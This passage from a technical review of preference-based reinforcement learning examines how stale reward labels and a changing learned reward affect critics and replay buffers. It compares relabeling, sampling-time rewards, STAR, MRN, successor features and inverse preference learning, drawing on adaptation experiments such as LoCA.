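3. It calculates how a small change in each predicted reward would have changed that result, and adjusts the reward model accordingly.
4. The real critic and the actor train on the same transitions with the adjusted rewards.

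The reward model also still learns from the comparisons in the usual way. Liu and colleagues consider both signals necessary because the ordinary loss keeps the rewards consistent with the teacher's preferences.

However, the critic's value is an imperfect measure of a segment, because it covers everything that would follow the first action under the current policy, not only the 50 steps the teacher saw. At γ = 0.99, about 60% of the weight falls on rewards after the segment has ended. An old clip may begin with the walker standing well and end with a fall that the current policy would avoid. A good critic would give the start of that clip a high value, although the teacher rejected it. MRN could then lower rewards that were correct. The copy in step 1 also starts from the current critic, so the reward model may partly adapt to stale values that would have faded anyway.

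MRN still did better than PEBBLE and SURF when comparisons were scarce. Its advantage shrank as Liu and colleagues raised the number of comparisons from 100 to 2,000 on a walker and a door-opening task, as one would expect if MRN mainly helps by getting more out of each comparison. The evidence that MRN makes the critic more accurate is weaker. On the walker, the mean squared error of the values was 0.12 for PEBBLE and 0.10 for MRN, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.02 over ten runs. Soft actor-critic trained on the true reward had an error of 0.07.

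*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) keeps the bilevel form but changes the outer problem. The outer loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, but the segments come from the policy that the reward would produce. Changing the reward therefore also changes which behaviour the reward model has to rank correctly. This builds QPA's focus on the current policy into the optimization problem.

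### A bounded margin and a cautious critic

Bai, Zhao and colleagues develop the method of their 2024 paper in *STAR* (2025), which has one remedy for the reward model and another for the critic.

The remedy for the reward model limits its confidence. If the teacher prefers segment A to segment B, the ordinary cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap between their predicted totals grows, so training never has a reason to stop widening it. With a tanh output and 50-step segments, the gap could in principle reach 100. STAR replaces the target of 1 for the preferred segment with 1 − e, and the target of 0 for the other with e. The loss for a pair is then lowest when the gap equals

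log((1 − e) / e)

With their setting of e = 0.05, the gap is log 19, or about 2.9, which is less than 0.06 per step, so a single comparison can no longer push the rewards to their extremes. The drawback is that a slight preference and a strong one have the same target. Even e = 0.01 improved performance noticeably, while large values introduced a bias. Tasks with few comparisons did best with a larger e, which is consistent with e guarding against overfitting. A fixed margin might also keep the scale of the reward steadier from one refit to the next, which would leave value estimates less out of date.

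STAR gives the critic a second, conservative value estimate that bootstraps only from actions in the buffer. Suppose the buffer contains two actions for one posture, with values of 10 and 14, and the ordinary critic estimates that a third, untried action is worth 20. If the actor chooses the third action, 20 enters the target. The conservative estimate instead uses a number between 12, the average of the stored actions' values, and 14, their maximum.

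The conservative critic works alongside the ordinary one and defines a reference policy that favours actions with high conservative values. The actor's objective includes a penalty for departing from that policy. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The actor can still choose an untried action if the ordinary critic's value for it is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

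Bai and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment, the conservative values never exceed the optimal ones, and equal them once the data covers every state and action. This guarantee is relative to the learned reward, so if the reward model overrates a hop in the buffer, the conservative critic will overrate it too.

They tested STAR on three simulated robots and three robot-arm tasks with between 100 and 4,000 comparisons. The scores below are averages over five runs on each task, divided by the score of soft actor-critic trained on the true reward.

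| Tasks | PEBBLE | SURF | MRN | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three simulated robots | 0.704 | 0.550 | 0.781 | 0.881 |
| Three robot-arm tasks | 0.358 | 0.309 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| All six | 0.531 | 0.430 | 0.698 | 0.941 |

STAR's overall average is 35% higher than MRN's. Most of that lead comes from the robot-arm tasks, where STAR matched the agent given the true reward. The ranking of the older methods is less stable, since SURF is behind PEBBLE here but was well ahead on the walker in Hu and colleagues' tests.

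On the cheetah task, Bai and colleagues also compared the critic's average value over 10,000 states with the true discounted return of the current policy. SURF overestimated the return by 32%, MRN by 25% and STAR by 7%. These figures cover only one task, and they combine the critic's error in estimating the learned reward with the difference between the learned and true rewards. Preferences don't determine the level of a learned reward, so a critic can estimate the learned return exactly and still differ from the true return.

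The ablation shows more clearly how much each remedy matters. The figures are returns for the cheetah and success rates for the robot-arm tasks.

| Version of STAR | Cheetah-run | Window-open | Sweep-into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 714 | 65% | 81% |
| Without the margin | 609 | 50% | 60% |
| Without the policy penalty | 580 | 41% | 51% |
| Without both | 492 | 10% | 42% |

Removing the policy penalty did more harm than removing the margin on all three tasks, although using either one alone was much better than using neither. Overestimated values therefore seem to be a serious problem, not just a symptom of an overconfident reward model.

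In experiments on fixed datasets, STAR trains the reward model once, labels the data once and then learns a policy, so the labels never go out of date. On four maze tasks with real human preferences, it averaged 58.7, compared with 20.2 for a plain reward model and 55.9 for the best earlier preference-based method. On four robot-arm datasets, it averaged 77.0, slightly below the 79.3 of an earlier method, IPL. Evidently, a preference-based agent can do badly even when its labels never change, and better reward and value learning can help it a great deal.

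STAR favors actions that are in the buffer, whereas QPA gives extra weight to recent ones, so the two methods influence the agent somewhat differently. If the walker's buffer consists mostly of hops, STAR's reference policy will choose the best-rated of the stored actions, but it may still discourage the actor from taking a stride that isn't in the buffer.

### What these methods would do without relabeling

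Supporters of relabeling can reply that all the online methods from QPA to STAR still relabel, so their improvements over PEBBLE show that relabeling is not enough on its own, but not that it is unnecessary. QPA and STAR relabel the whole buffer after each refit, and MRN relabels the transitions it samples with the latest reward model. Bai and colleagues (2024) give the usual reason for relabeling, which is to reduce the effect of a changing reward. Zhao and colleagues' traffic-light agent is a clear case where old labels would be misleading, because it fills its first buffer while training on an arbitrary stand-in reward.

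Comparing the importance of old labels and old experience would require training agents with and without relabeling, under both uniform and hybrid replay. The effects might overlap, because hybrid replay can also reduce the share of old labels in a batch. Suppose a walker is trained without relabeling, and its reward model is about to be refit at step 190,000, 20,000 steps after the last refit. About 11% of each batch would have labels from the current reward model under uniform replay, compared with about 55% under hybrid replay, where the whole recent half would have current labels. But immediately after a refit, the share would be zero under either scheme.

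Old labels might occasionally be better than new ones. An early label came from a reward model fitted when the labelled behaviour was current, while QPA's later comparisons all cover different behaviour. The new model still trains on the early comparisons, which makes this less likely, but it must also fit every comparison the teacher has made since.

STAR probably depends on relabeling more than PEBBLE does. Its conservative critic learns only from stored actions and their labels, so an old reward of +0.8 for hopping would make the hop look like a well-supported choice. The policy penalty would then keep the walker hopping after the teacher had rejected it.

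## The case for not storing reward labels

A stored reward can go out of date, and the reward model can recompute it whenever the agent needs it. Some agents therefore keep no rewards in the buffer, or have no buffer at all. Other designs let the reward change but make the change less disruptive to the critic, and one uses no reward model. Each design removes some effects of old rewards but leaves others.

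### Learning only from fresh experience

Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because these had already worked with a changing reward in adversarial imitation learning. For Atari games they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), and for simulated robots they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

Their A2C agent plays 16 copies of a game at once, takes five steps in each, updates its networks on those 80 steps and then discards the data. By contrast, a transition in PEBBLE's walker run appears in about 1,000 batches on average, if the agent makes one update per step.

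A2C also has a value function, which goes out of date at a refit just as PEBBLE's critic does. In the simplest policy gradient method, though, an outdated value function does less harm. The method changes the policy's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(a | s) × [G − b(s)]

Here G is the discounted reward that actually followed the action, and b(s) is the value function's estimate for the state, called a baseline. The baseline reduces noise. It is the same for every action in a state, so its average effect on the policy is

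Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) b(s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ 1 = 0

where the sums run over the actions. Suppose the baseline for the one-legged hop is still 50 when the correct value is 20. Every action in that state then looks 30 worse than it should. This makes the updates noisier, but on average it doesn't favour one action over another. Soft actor-critic's actor learns from the critic's values alone, so an outdated difference between two actions leads it to the wrong one.

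Christiano and colleagues don't give this argument, and it holds only partly for the algorithms they used, which estimate part of the return with a value function. A2C adds up five rewards and takes the rest from the value function, so an old value still enters with a weight of 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. TRPO, with their settings, combines returns of many lengths, which include 33 steps of rewards on average before the value function supplies the rest. In both cases, old values can distort the policy update if two actions lead to states whose values are wrong by different amounts.

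The drawback is the amount of experience required. The Atari agents trained for 50 million timesteps, which is over 900 hours of play at 15 steps per second. In a simulator this took about a day and cost about $25 in computing, less than the $36 that Christiano and colleagues estimated for five hours of a rater's time at the US minimum wage. A real robot would take far longer because it can't run faster than real time.

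Adversarial imitation learning gives a better idea of how much more data on-policy training needs, because researchers have trained it both on-policy and off-policy. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the on-policy version can need 25 million transitions with TRPO and about 10 million with PPO. Their off-policy version needed a tenth as many on average. Christiano and colleagues had cited adversarial imitation learning in favour of policy gradients, but it also works off-policy, with a reward that changes even more often than theirs.

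Slow learning may also take more of the teacher's time, as PEBBLE's lead over Preference PPO suggests, and this is probably the strongest objection to on-policy learning here. On-policy learning discards the old labels and states, but the policy and the reward model keep whatever they learned earlier, and the agent has to collect new steps to replace the discarded data.

### Rewards computed when the agent draws a transition

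A replay buffer can store experience without rewards. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a deep Q-network (DQN), an off-policy agent that picks actions directly from its critic's values. Each transition in its buffer consists of an observation, an action, a discount factor and the next observation. The current reward model computes the rewards whenever the agent draws a batch.

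Stored reward labels would have become outdated in this setup. The buffer holds the latest million steps of play and a permanent set of expert demonstrations. Training runs for 500 iterations of 100,000 steps, and the reward model is retrained after each one, so by the end, a reward stored with a demonstration at the start would come from a model that had since been retrained hundreds of times. The agent also starts learning from the demonstrations while the reward model is still untrained and its predictions are small random numbers. After the first comparisons, the agent trains on another 60,000 batches of the same demonstrations with more meaningful rewards.

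The reward model stays fixed within each iteration, so computing a reward when a transition is sampled gives the same value that relabeling would have stored. With the same random samples, the agent would learn the same thing either way. The evidence that relabeling helps PEBBLE therefore also supports computing rewards at sampling time.

The cost can be very different. Relabeling scores each stored transition once per refit and each new one when it arrives. Computing at the draw means scoring a transition every time it enters a batch. For the walker's first 200,000 steps, that is about 1.2 million predictions with relabeling and 205 million without. The Atari agent updates only once every four steps, on 32 transitions, which makes 800,000 draws per iteration. Relabeling a full buffer would take about 1.1 million predictions, so here the two cost about the same. (The agent also uses three-step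 returns, which need rewards for the following two steps and could raise the 800,000 to 2.4 million.)

A compromise is to score a transition the first time the agent draws it after a refit, then store the result with the reward model's version number. This would save almost no computation for the walker, because the agent draws nearly every transition many times between refits. In the Atari setup, with uniform sampling, the agent would draw only about 55% of the buffer during an iteration, so the compromise would cut the computation for relabeling by about 45%.

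Computing rewards at the draw also prevents bugs such as a relabeling loop that skips old transitions after the buffer wraps around. But the Atari buffer still stores the critic's error on each transition, which depends on old rewards. The agent draws transitions with probability proportional to the square root of this error, so one with an error of 0.01 comes up a tenth as often as one with an error of 1. The agent updates the stored error only when it adds or draws the transition. If a refit changes the reward of a transition the critic has learned well, the true error jumps, but the stored one stays small until the agent draws that transition. Some of the transitions that most need correcting may therefore wait longest. An agent that relabels would have the same problem if it used this kind of sampling without also recomputing the errors.

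Kostrikov and colleagues had a stronger reason to compute rewards when transitions are sampled. Their reward comes from a discriminator that trains throughout the run, so keeping stored labels current would mean relabeling the whole buffer after every update. The discriminator also learns from the buffer, so it compares the expert with a mixture of all the agent's past policies, not just the current one. An exact correction would weight each transition by how likely the current policy is to produce it. They expected these weights to be hard to estimate and to make training noisy, and found that the method worked well without them.

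They also learn a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode, where most methods assume zero. This would help with the arbitrary offset of a preference-based reward. In the earlier example, where the episode ends when the walker falls, staying up was worth −5 and falling about 0. Suppose the reward model also scores the time after a fall, at −0.08 per step. Falling is then worth about −8, so the walker should stay up. If a refit adds 0.1 to every prediction, staying up is worth 5 and falling 2, so the best choice doesn't change. The teacher would have to compare some clips that continue after a fall, because otherwise the reward model's score for that time would be a guess.

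Standard software can compute rewards when transitions are drawn from the replay buffer. The *imitation* library (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) includes Christiano and colleagues' method and lets users combine it with any of seven standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Its *Developer Guide* describes a replay buffer wrapper that returns transitions with rewards from a chosen reward function. Someone who replaces PPO with soft actor-critic can therefore get current labels without writing a relabeling loop.

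Ibarz and colleagues compared their scores, without demonstrations, with those of Christiano and colleagues' on-policy agent. Both agents trained for 50 million steps.

| Game | DQN, 6,800 comparisons | A2C, 5,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Neither agent is better overall. Some of the differences have little to do with the changing reward. In Enduro, for instance, the on-policy agent rarely passes other cars by random exploration, so it has little to learn from. The table shows that a replay buffer can work with a changing reward, which was not obvious in 2017. Both agents had the same amount of experience, so the table doesn't show whether replay reduces the experience needed.

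The main objection to computing rewards when transitions are sampled is that it solves no more than relabeling does. It leaves the critic, the policy and the mix of old states in the buffer unchanged. Blondé and colleagues' imitation agent always had fresh rewards, but its training was still fragile.

### Slowing the reward down, or stopping it

If the critic can't keep up with changes in the reward, one remedy is to change the reward more slowly. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023) presents a method that learns a reward from an overall score, such as a formula that combines the speed and delay of a computer network. No teacher compares clips, but the reward still changes while the agent trains. The method keeps a second copy of the reward network, called the target reward network, and updates it only at regular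 intervals. The agent trains on a weighted sum of the two networks' predictions, so part of its reward always comes from an earlier version of the reward network.

They also set the learning rates so that the reward network learns at least as fast as the critic, and the critic at least as fast as the actor. The reasoning comes from actor-critic theory. If the actor learns slowly enough, the critic and the reward network can each treat the policy as nearly fixed and almost catch up with it. Making the reward network learn fast is slightly at odds with using a target reward network, which delays the effect of what has been learned.

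When Qian and colleagues removed the target reward network in a driving simulator, performance fell and became more variable. The ablation covers only one task and an on-policy agent, and it doesn't vary the learning rates. Keddouri and colleagues found that a team of off-policy agents did far better when each update moved the reward weights only a fifth of the way, a result that is more relevant to PEBBLE.

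The earlier idealised calculation for PEBBLE's target network can show how a slower change in reward would affect the critic's error. Suppose the reward moves steadily from the old model's to the new model's over 20,000 gradient steps instead of changing all at once. The table gives the critic's error as a share of the total change in value.

| Error pattern | Largest error against the reward in use, sudden change | The same, gradual change | Error against the new reward after 20,000 steps, sudden change | The same, gradual change |
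|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 100% | 79% | 61% | 79% |
| Two conditions, switching about every 20 steps | 100% | 18% | 0.4% | 18% |

A gradual change keeps the critic much closer to the reward it is training on, at least for errors that fade reasonably fast. But after 20,000 steps the critic is further from the new reward than it would have been after a sudden change, and the agent has spent that time earning some reward for behaviour the teacher had already rejected. This is the obvious objection to a target reward network, which deliberately keeps using an old reward. A target network also doesn't remove stale labels, because an off-policy agent would still have to relabel its buffer each time the network changed, or compute rewards when it samples transitions.

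In the extreme case, the reward never changes, so no label or value goes out of date. The endless volleys in Pong came from an ablation of this kind, in which the reward model was trained only on comparisons collected at the start (5,000 for Atari). Christiano and colleagues attribute the poor results to the change in the states the agent visits. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the early comparisons didn't cover, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable.

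That reward model had seen only early behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues tested a fully trained one by freezing the reward model from the best of their finished runs and using it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model had changed throughout training, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the agent found behaviour that the model overrated, so its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed. With continuing feedback, the annotator can mark such behaviour down soon after it appears.

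This result counts somewhat against the lag argument, since a fixed reward should have helped in at least a few games if a changing one did serious harm. But freezing the model also removes the teacher's corrections, and losing them could hide a gain in stability.

McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, warn that researchers usually judge a learned reward by the policy that trained alongside it, and so may miss rewards that can't train a new policy from scratch. One possible reason the original policy still performs well is that it keeps habits it learned from earlier versions of the reward. A walker that learned to balance in its first sessions may not need its final reward model to teach balance well. In that case, an agent that removed all influence of the earlier rewards would lose useful behavior.

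### Values that take the reward as an input

An ordinary critic has the reward built into its weights, so a new reward means new training. Successor features, an idea that goes back to 1993, separate the two. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a few features of each step:

r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a)

For the walker, φ₁ could measure forward progress and φ₂ the use of both legs. The successor features ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the discounted totals of φ₁ and φ₂ that the walker will collect if it takes an action and then follows its current policy. The value of the action is

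Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a)

We assume that the agent usually keeps hopping after a hop and striding after a stride. Before a refit, the reward model's weights are 0.8 for progress and 0 for the other feature, so only progress counts. Refitting on new comparisons changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.5.

| Action | ψ₁, progress | ψ₂, both legs | Q with the old weights | Q with the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
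| Hop | 60 | 10 | 48 | 29 |
| Stride | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The stride's estimated value exceeds the hop's as soon as the reward weights change, without any gradient steps, whereas an ordinary critic would have needed thousands. The targets for ψ have the usual form, φ(s, a) + γψ(s′, a′), but they contain no reward, so refitting the weights can't make them stale.

Successor features remove the delay that comes from the reward, but the new values are correct only for the old policy. Once the walker begins to stride more, the totals that follow each action change, and the agent has to relearn ψ by bootstrapping at the usual speed.

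A more serious objection is that the features must stay fixed, but each refit can change every layer of PEBBLE's reward network. An agent could freeze every layer except the last and use its 256 inputs as features, but then the critic would have to predict 256 totals for every action. The frozen features would also come from the earliest comparisons, which are the least informative about good walking. If the reward computed from these features is off by 0.01 at each step, the values can be off by 1 at γ = 0.99.

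*Dual-Force* (Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius, 2025) learns a varied set of robot skills from a fixed dataset, and the reward for each skill changes at every iteration. Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius found that a value function that takes one gradient step per iteration towards this changing target can become unstable and disrupt the rest of the training. They therefore give the value function and the policy a description of the current reward as an extra input, an approach that doesn't need a weighted sum.

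The description comes from a functional reward encoding, which Frans and colleagues proposed in 2024. An encoder network compresses a sample of states and their rewards into a short code z, which a second network uses to predict the rewards of other states. Kolev and colleagues train the encoder in advance on random linear functions, small random networks and a few hand-designed rewards. They average z over several random samples of states because a single sample gives a noisy code.

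For a preference-based agent, the critic would become Q(s, a, z). After a refit, the new reward model would score a few hundred stored states, the encoder would turn the scores into a new z, and the critic's values would change at once. What the critic had learned about the old reward would stay tied to the old code, so the agent would have less need to overwrite it. Kolev and colleagues store the code of every reward met in training, so the policy can later perform an earlier skill when given the matching code.

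On a simulated four-legged robot, the method recovered low, middle and high walking postures from a dataset that contained all three. In a second task, the robot had to reach a point behind a box. When a fence blocked one side, several of the learned skills did better than a policy trained to imitate the expert. The main experiments include no version of the method without the encoding, so they don't show how much the encoding contributes to stability.

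This approach extrapolates the values for a new reward from rewards the network has already trained on, so they may be wrong. The code can also omit what the teacher cares about. If two successive reward models differ only in how they score one-legged hops, and the sampled states include few hops, both models will get nearly the same code and the critic's values will hardly change after the refit.

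### Learning values directly from comparisons

Inverse preference learning, which Hejna and Sadigh introduced in 2023, has no separate reward model to go out of date. It turns the Bellman equation around. A critic normally learns its values from rewards, but for a given policy every set of values also implies exactly one reward:

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of the next state, averaged over what might happen. The method adds up these implied rewards over each segment and puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward model's. The cross-entropy loss then trains the critic directly on the teacher's choices. There are no labels to store, and a new comparison affects the values without passing through a refit.

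The values still have to change consistently. If a steady one-legged hop has a value of 50 at every step, its implied reward is 50 − 0.99 × 50 = 0.5. Suppose a new comparison suggests a reward of 0.2 instead. Lowering the value of one state to 49.7 gives the right reward there, but the step before it now leads to a slightly worse state, so that step's implied reward rises to about 0.8. The segment's total reward falls by only 0.003. To get 0.2 at every step, the critic has to lower the value of every state in the hop to 20, just as it would with a relabeled buffer.

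The critic could also satisfy the comparison by cutting the value of the segment's first state from 50 to 35. This change would lower the total as much as a reward of 0.2 at all 50 steps would, but it would imply a reward of −14.5 for a single step. Hejna and Sadigh penalize large implied rewards to discourage such solutions.

The method's main weakness for an agent that keeps learning is that its implied reward can drift between feedback sessions. V changes whenever the policy does, so r_Q can change without new feedback from the teacher. The critic also has to learn both how the walker moves and what the teacher prefers from the comparisons, whereas a reward model only has to learn the teacher's preferences. Transitions outside the comparisons contribute only through the penalty and the estimate of V.

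Most of the evidence for inverse preference learning comes from fixed datasets, including the robot-arm tasks on which it scored slightly higher than STAR. The comparisons in such a dataset never change, so we can infer little from these results about how the method would handle a teacher who keeps giving new preferences while the walker learns.

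## Where the views part and what the experiments show

The views disagree about how much each trace of an earlier reward matters, and experiments could settle this. Most of the relevant experiments come from related problems, where the reward or environment changes but there is no teacher or reward model to refit. They still help to show how quickly deep agents stop pursuing an old reward, whether stale labels or the changing reward does more damage, and whether old transitions are worth keeping.

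### How quickly a deep agent gives up an old reward

The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test changes the reward in one small region and measures how long an agent takes to change its behaviour everywhere else. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) based the test on experiments that neuroscientists use to detect planning in humans and animals. The environment has two goals on opposite sides, worth 4 and 2, and the agent trains until it has learned to head for the better one. The reward for that goal then drops to 1, and the agent trains for a while confined to a small zone around it. Finally, the agent trains everywhere, and the test measures how much more experience it needs before it reliably heads for the other goal.

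The LoCA regret is the sum, over all training steps, of the share of test episodes that the agent still fails. The table gives the results for a small grid world, averaged over ten runs. The middle column shows the regret for agents that start from scratch on the new task.

| Method | From scratch | After learning the old reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68,250 | 39,520 |
| Sarsa(λ), which passes each reward back over many steps | 30,090 | 14,920 |
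| Learned model, one value updated per step | 10,250 | 1,720 |
| Learned model, all values recomputed at every step | 7,290 | 0 |

The last two methods learn the same model of the environment, including the new reward, and differ only in how thoroughly they update their values. The 1,720 steps are therefore due to stale values alone. This is the cleanest measurement of the lag so far, and the lag is much smaller than Q-learning's regret.

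All four methods also did better when they had first learned the old reward than when they started from scratch, which is some evidence against resets. But these agents had no replay buffer, so starting from scratch meant exploring the grid again. An agent that resets its critic but keeps its buffer loses much less.

van Seijen and colleagues found another way for old behaviour to persist. A model that predicted one step ahead had a regret of 1,680, but one that predicted two steps ahead had 24,870, because its predictions assumed that the agent would continue with its old policy. Multi-step returns computed from a replay buffer could have a similar fault. Relabeling corrects all the rewards in a stored three-step stretch, but the second and third actions are still the ones an earlier policy chose.

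Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test to pass or fail. To pass, an agent must behave almost optimally from any starting point while still training only in the zone around the changed goal. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a model of the world from images, on a jointed arm with two targets. Both failed, whether they kept their replay buffer or cleared it when the reward changed. With the old buffer, DreamerV2's reward predictions for the changed target stayed too high. Clearing the buffer corrected those predictions, but the agent forgot the rewards everywhere else.

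Their grid-world experiments also show that a partly corrected value function can be worse than an uncorrected one. An agent that updated only the value of its current state wandered back and forth between the goals and mostly earned nothing. Sarsa(λ) didn't adapt, so it kept walking to the changed goal and collecting its reward of 1. A third agent passed the test using the same kind of model as the first, but updating randomly chosen states.

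*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) addresses the buffer problem by deleting selectively. When a new transition arrives in a well-covered area, the buffer drops the oldest transition from nearby states and leaves other areas unchanged. A network trained on early random exploration estimates which states are nearby, meaning only a few actions apart.

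With an ordinary large buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 for the changed target, halfway between the old reward of 4 and the new reward of 1. A critic trained on an equal mixture of old and new labels would make the same error. With local forgetting, the prediction was about 1, and the agent retained what it had learned about the other target. PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler agent called deep Dyna-Q all passed the test with the local-forgetting buffer. On a task where a car must climb a hill, that buffer held about 30,000 transitions, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million.

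For PlaNet and DreamerV2, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues removed the outdated rewards but kept the transitions, which still describe the arm's movement correctly. This is close to relabeling, except that the agent has no new rewards to replace the old ones.

In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) divided the environment into regions with similar rewards and cleared only the data from the region where the reward had changed. Their agents adapted much faster than those with local forgetting, including in harder versions of the environment with noisy rewards and a slippery zone around the changed goal.

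Relabeling the replay buffer avoids the choice between forgetting and mixing old rewards with new ones. The agents in these tests have to detect the reward change and can't calculate the new reward for an old transition. In preference-based learning, the time of each refit is known, and the updated reward model can rescore every stored transition. In the LoCA test, relabeling with an accurate reward model would change every stored reward of 4 to 1 and leave every reward of 2 unchanged. Random draws from the buffer would then update values throughout the environment, as they did for the grid-world agent that passed.

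The failures with ordinary buffers are therefore evidence for relabeling, but they reveal little about any problems that remain after it. The successes with local forgetting are more informative. Once the rewards were nearly right everywhere, deep networks that had trained at length on the old reward reached near-optimal behaviour without a reset. This makes permanent damage less likely, at least on small tasks. But these successes show only that an agent adapts eventually, while PEBBLE's walker has only 20,000 steps to adapt before its reward changes again.

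*Reward Inflation* (2026) includes a test that gives a rough idea of how long soft actor-critic takes to adapt to a changed reward. A simulated cheetah learned to run forward for a million steps, after which the reward favoured running backward. Over eight runs per condition, the paper's reward-inflation method at a 2% setting led to faster recovery than no inflation (p = 0.044), mainly in the first 200,000 steps after the switch. The two conditions performed similarly later. Those 200,000 steps are ten times the walker's interval between refits, but the cheetah also had to learn a new gait, and few refits reverse the task completely.

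A test on Catch, a simple game in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball, shows how easily a problem with the data can be mistaken for a problem with the network. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) compared DQN with Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search, after reversing the effects of the actions. At first DQN seemed to recover much more slowly, with an average score after the switch 0.516 lower than Disco103's. With a replay buffer of matched capacity, DQN scored 0.090 higher than Disco103, and with a buffer cleared at the switch it scored 0.315 higher. DQN had recovered slowly because of its old data, not its old weights. Relabeling the rewards could not have fixed that data, because reversing the actions made the stored next states wrong.

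### Stale labels or a moving reward

The multi-agent experiments by Keddouri and colleagues come closest to separating the damage from stale labels and the damage from a changing reward, although they don't quite do it. The extra reward there is potential shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a weighted sum of five features of the state and a language model sets the weights. Keddouri and colleagues describe four ways in which changing the weights can do harm:

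1. Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged only while the weights stay fixed. If they change between two steps, the potentials from successive steps no longer cancel, and the remainder can favour the wrong policy.
2. The buffer holds rewards computed with old weights, so each training batch mixes several objectives.
3. The reward changes faster than the value function can follow.
4. The targets become noisier because the reward can change between computing a target and applying the update. The target network, which the agent replaces only every 200 episodes, makes this worse.

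Relabeling would remove the second problem. It would also remove the first from the stored data, because all the potentials would come from the same weights and cancel again. The third and fourth problems would remain. An agent could relabel with little computation here by storing five numbers with each transition, one value of γφ(s′) − φ(s) for each feature φ, and multiplying them by the current weights. Training a team this way would have shown how much of the collapse came from old labels.

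However, none of the conditions included relabeling. With new weights every episode, success on the landmark task collapsed in all five runs, ending between 11.7% and 18.0%. One of the two slower schedules fixed the weights within each phase, and the other moved them a fifth of the way each episode. Both beat the team without the extra reward, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.32). In a StarCraft battle that teams already won 98.8% of the time, changing the weights every episode lowered the win rate to 96.4%, while the slower schedules kept it above 99%.

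Both slower schedules reduce the movement of the reward as well as the inconsistency of the labels, so their results can't directly show which of the two was the cause. But the details suggest that labels from superseded instructions were not the main problem. Smoothing that moves a fifth of the way to the target each episode completes about 99% of any change within 20 episodes, while the buffer holds 5,000. After the operator's instruction changed, a smoothed team therefore kept nearly as many labels from the old instruction as an unsmoothed one, yet it did well. A team with fixed weights in each phase also did well, although its buffer contained old labels for thousands of episodes after each phase began.

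Smoothing mainly removes the language model's random variation between queries. If this variation is independent across queries, smoothing cuts the spread of the weights to a third of its original size and the typical change between episodes to about 15%. Rapid fluctuation therefore probably caused the collapse. That fluctuation also adds noise to the stored labels, so the result still doesn't show whether the damage came through the buffer or the moving target.

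In a test of other smoothing speeds, final success did not fall steadily as the speed increased, which it should have done if speed alone determined the damage. Success was 75% when the weights moved a twentieth of the way per episode, 42% at a tenth, 86% at a fifth, 57.5% at three tenths and 85% at a half. Each speed was run only once, and the differences may be mostly chance.

The extra reward was also so small that stale labels could never be very wrong. In preference-based learning the whole reward is learned, and an early label of +0.8 can become −0.6, so old labels may well do more harm there, as the relabeling ablations suggest. However, the reward in PEBBLE's walker task changes only ten times in a run, rather than once per episode, so its schedule is more like the fixed phases that worked well.

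Keddouri and colleagues predict that a larger replay buffer would worsen the collapse and that intermediate update rates would give intermediate results, but they tested neither prediction.

They leave open how to bound the error in the critic's targets, given the reward's drift and the buffer's age. The error from old reward labels is easy to bound. If no refit changes a reward by more than δ, a label k refits old is wrong by at most kδ, and relabeling removes this error. The error in the bootstrapped value is harder to bound because it depends on everything the critic has trained on since each change and on how the network generalises.

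*On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Xie and Feng, 2021) derives a related bound on the bias of policy gradients computed from stored experience. The bias grows with the age of the data and with how far the policy has moved since the agent collected it, and shrinks if the influence of the starting state fades quickly. The reward function is fixed, so the bound covers data from old policies but not rewards from old reward models, and preference-based learning would need a bound that covers both.

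### Whether to keep old transitions

Clearing the buffer helped DQN in Catch, but ruined what PlaNet and DreamerV2 had learned about distant rewards. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) studied when an agent should forget. They trained a simulated walker with DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2, and then changed the strength of its motors. One version of the agent trained on its full history, and the other only on its newest 10,000 transitions. The table shows each version's average return after the change, over five runs.

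| Change to the walker | Full history | Newest 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 |
| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 |
| Motors alternating between half and full strength | 481 | 290 |
| No change | 936 | 735 |

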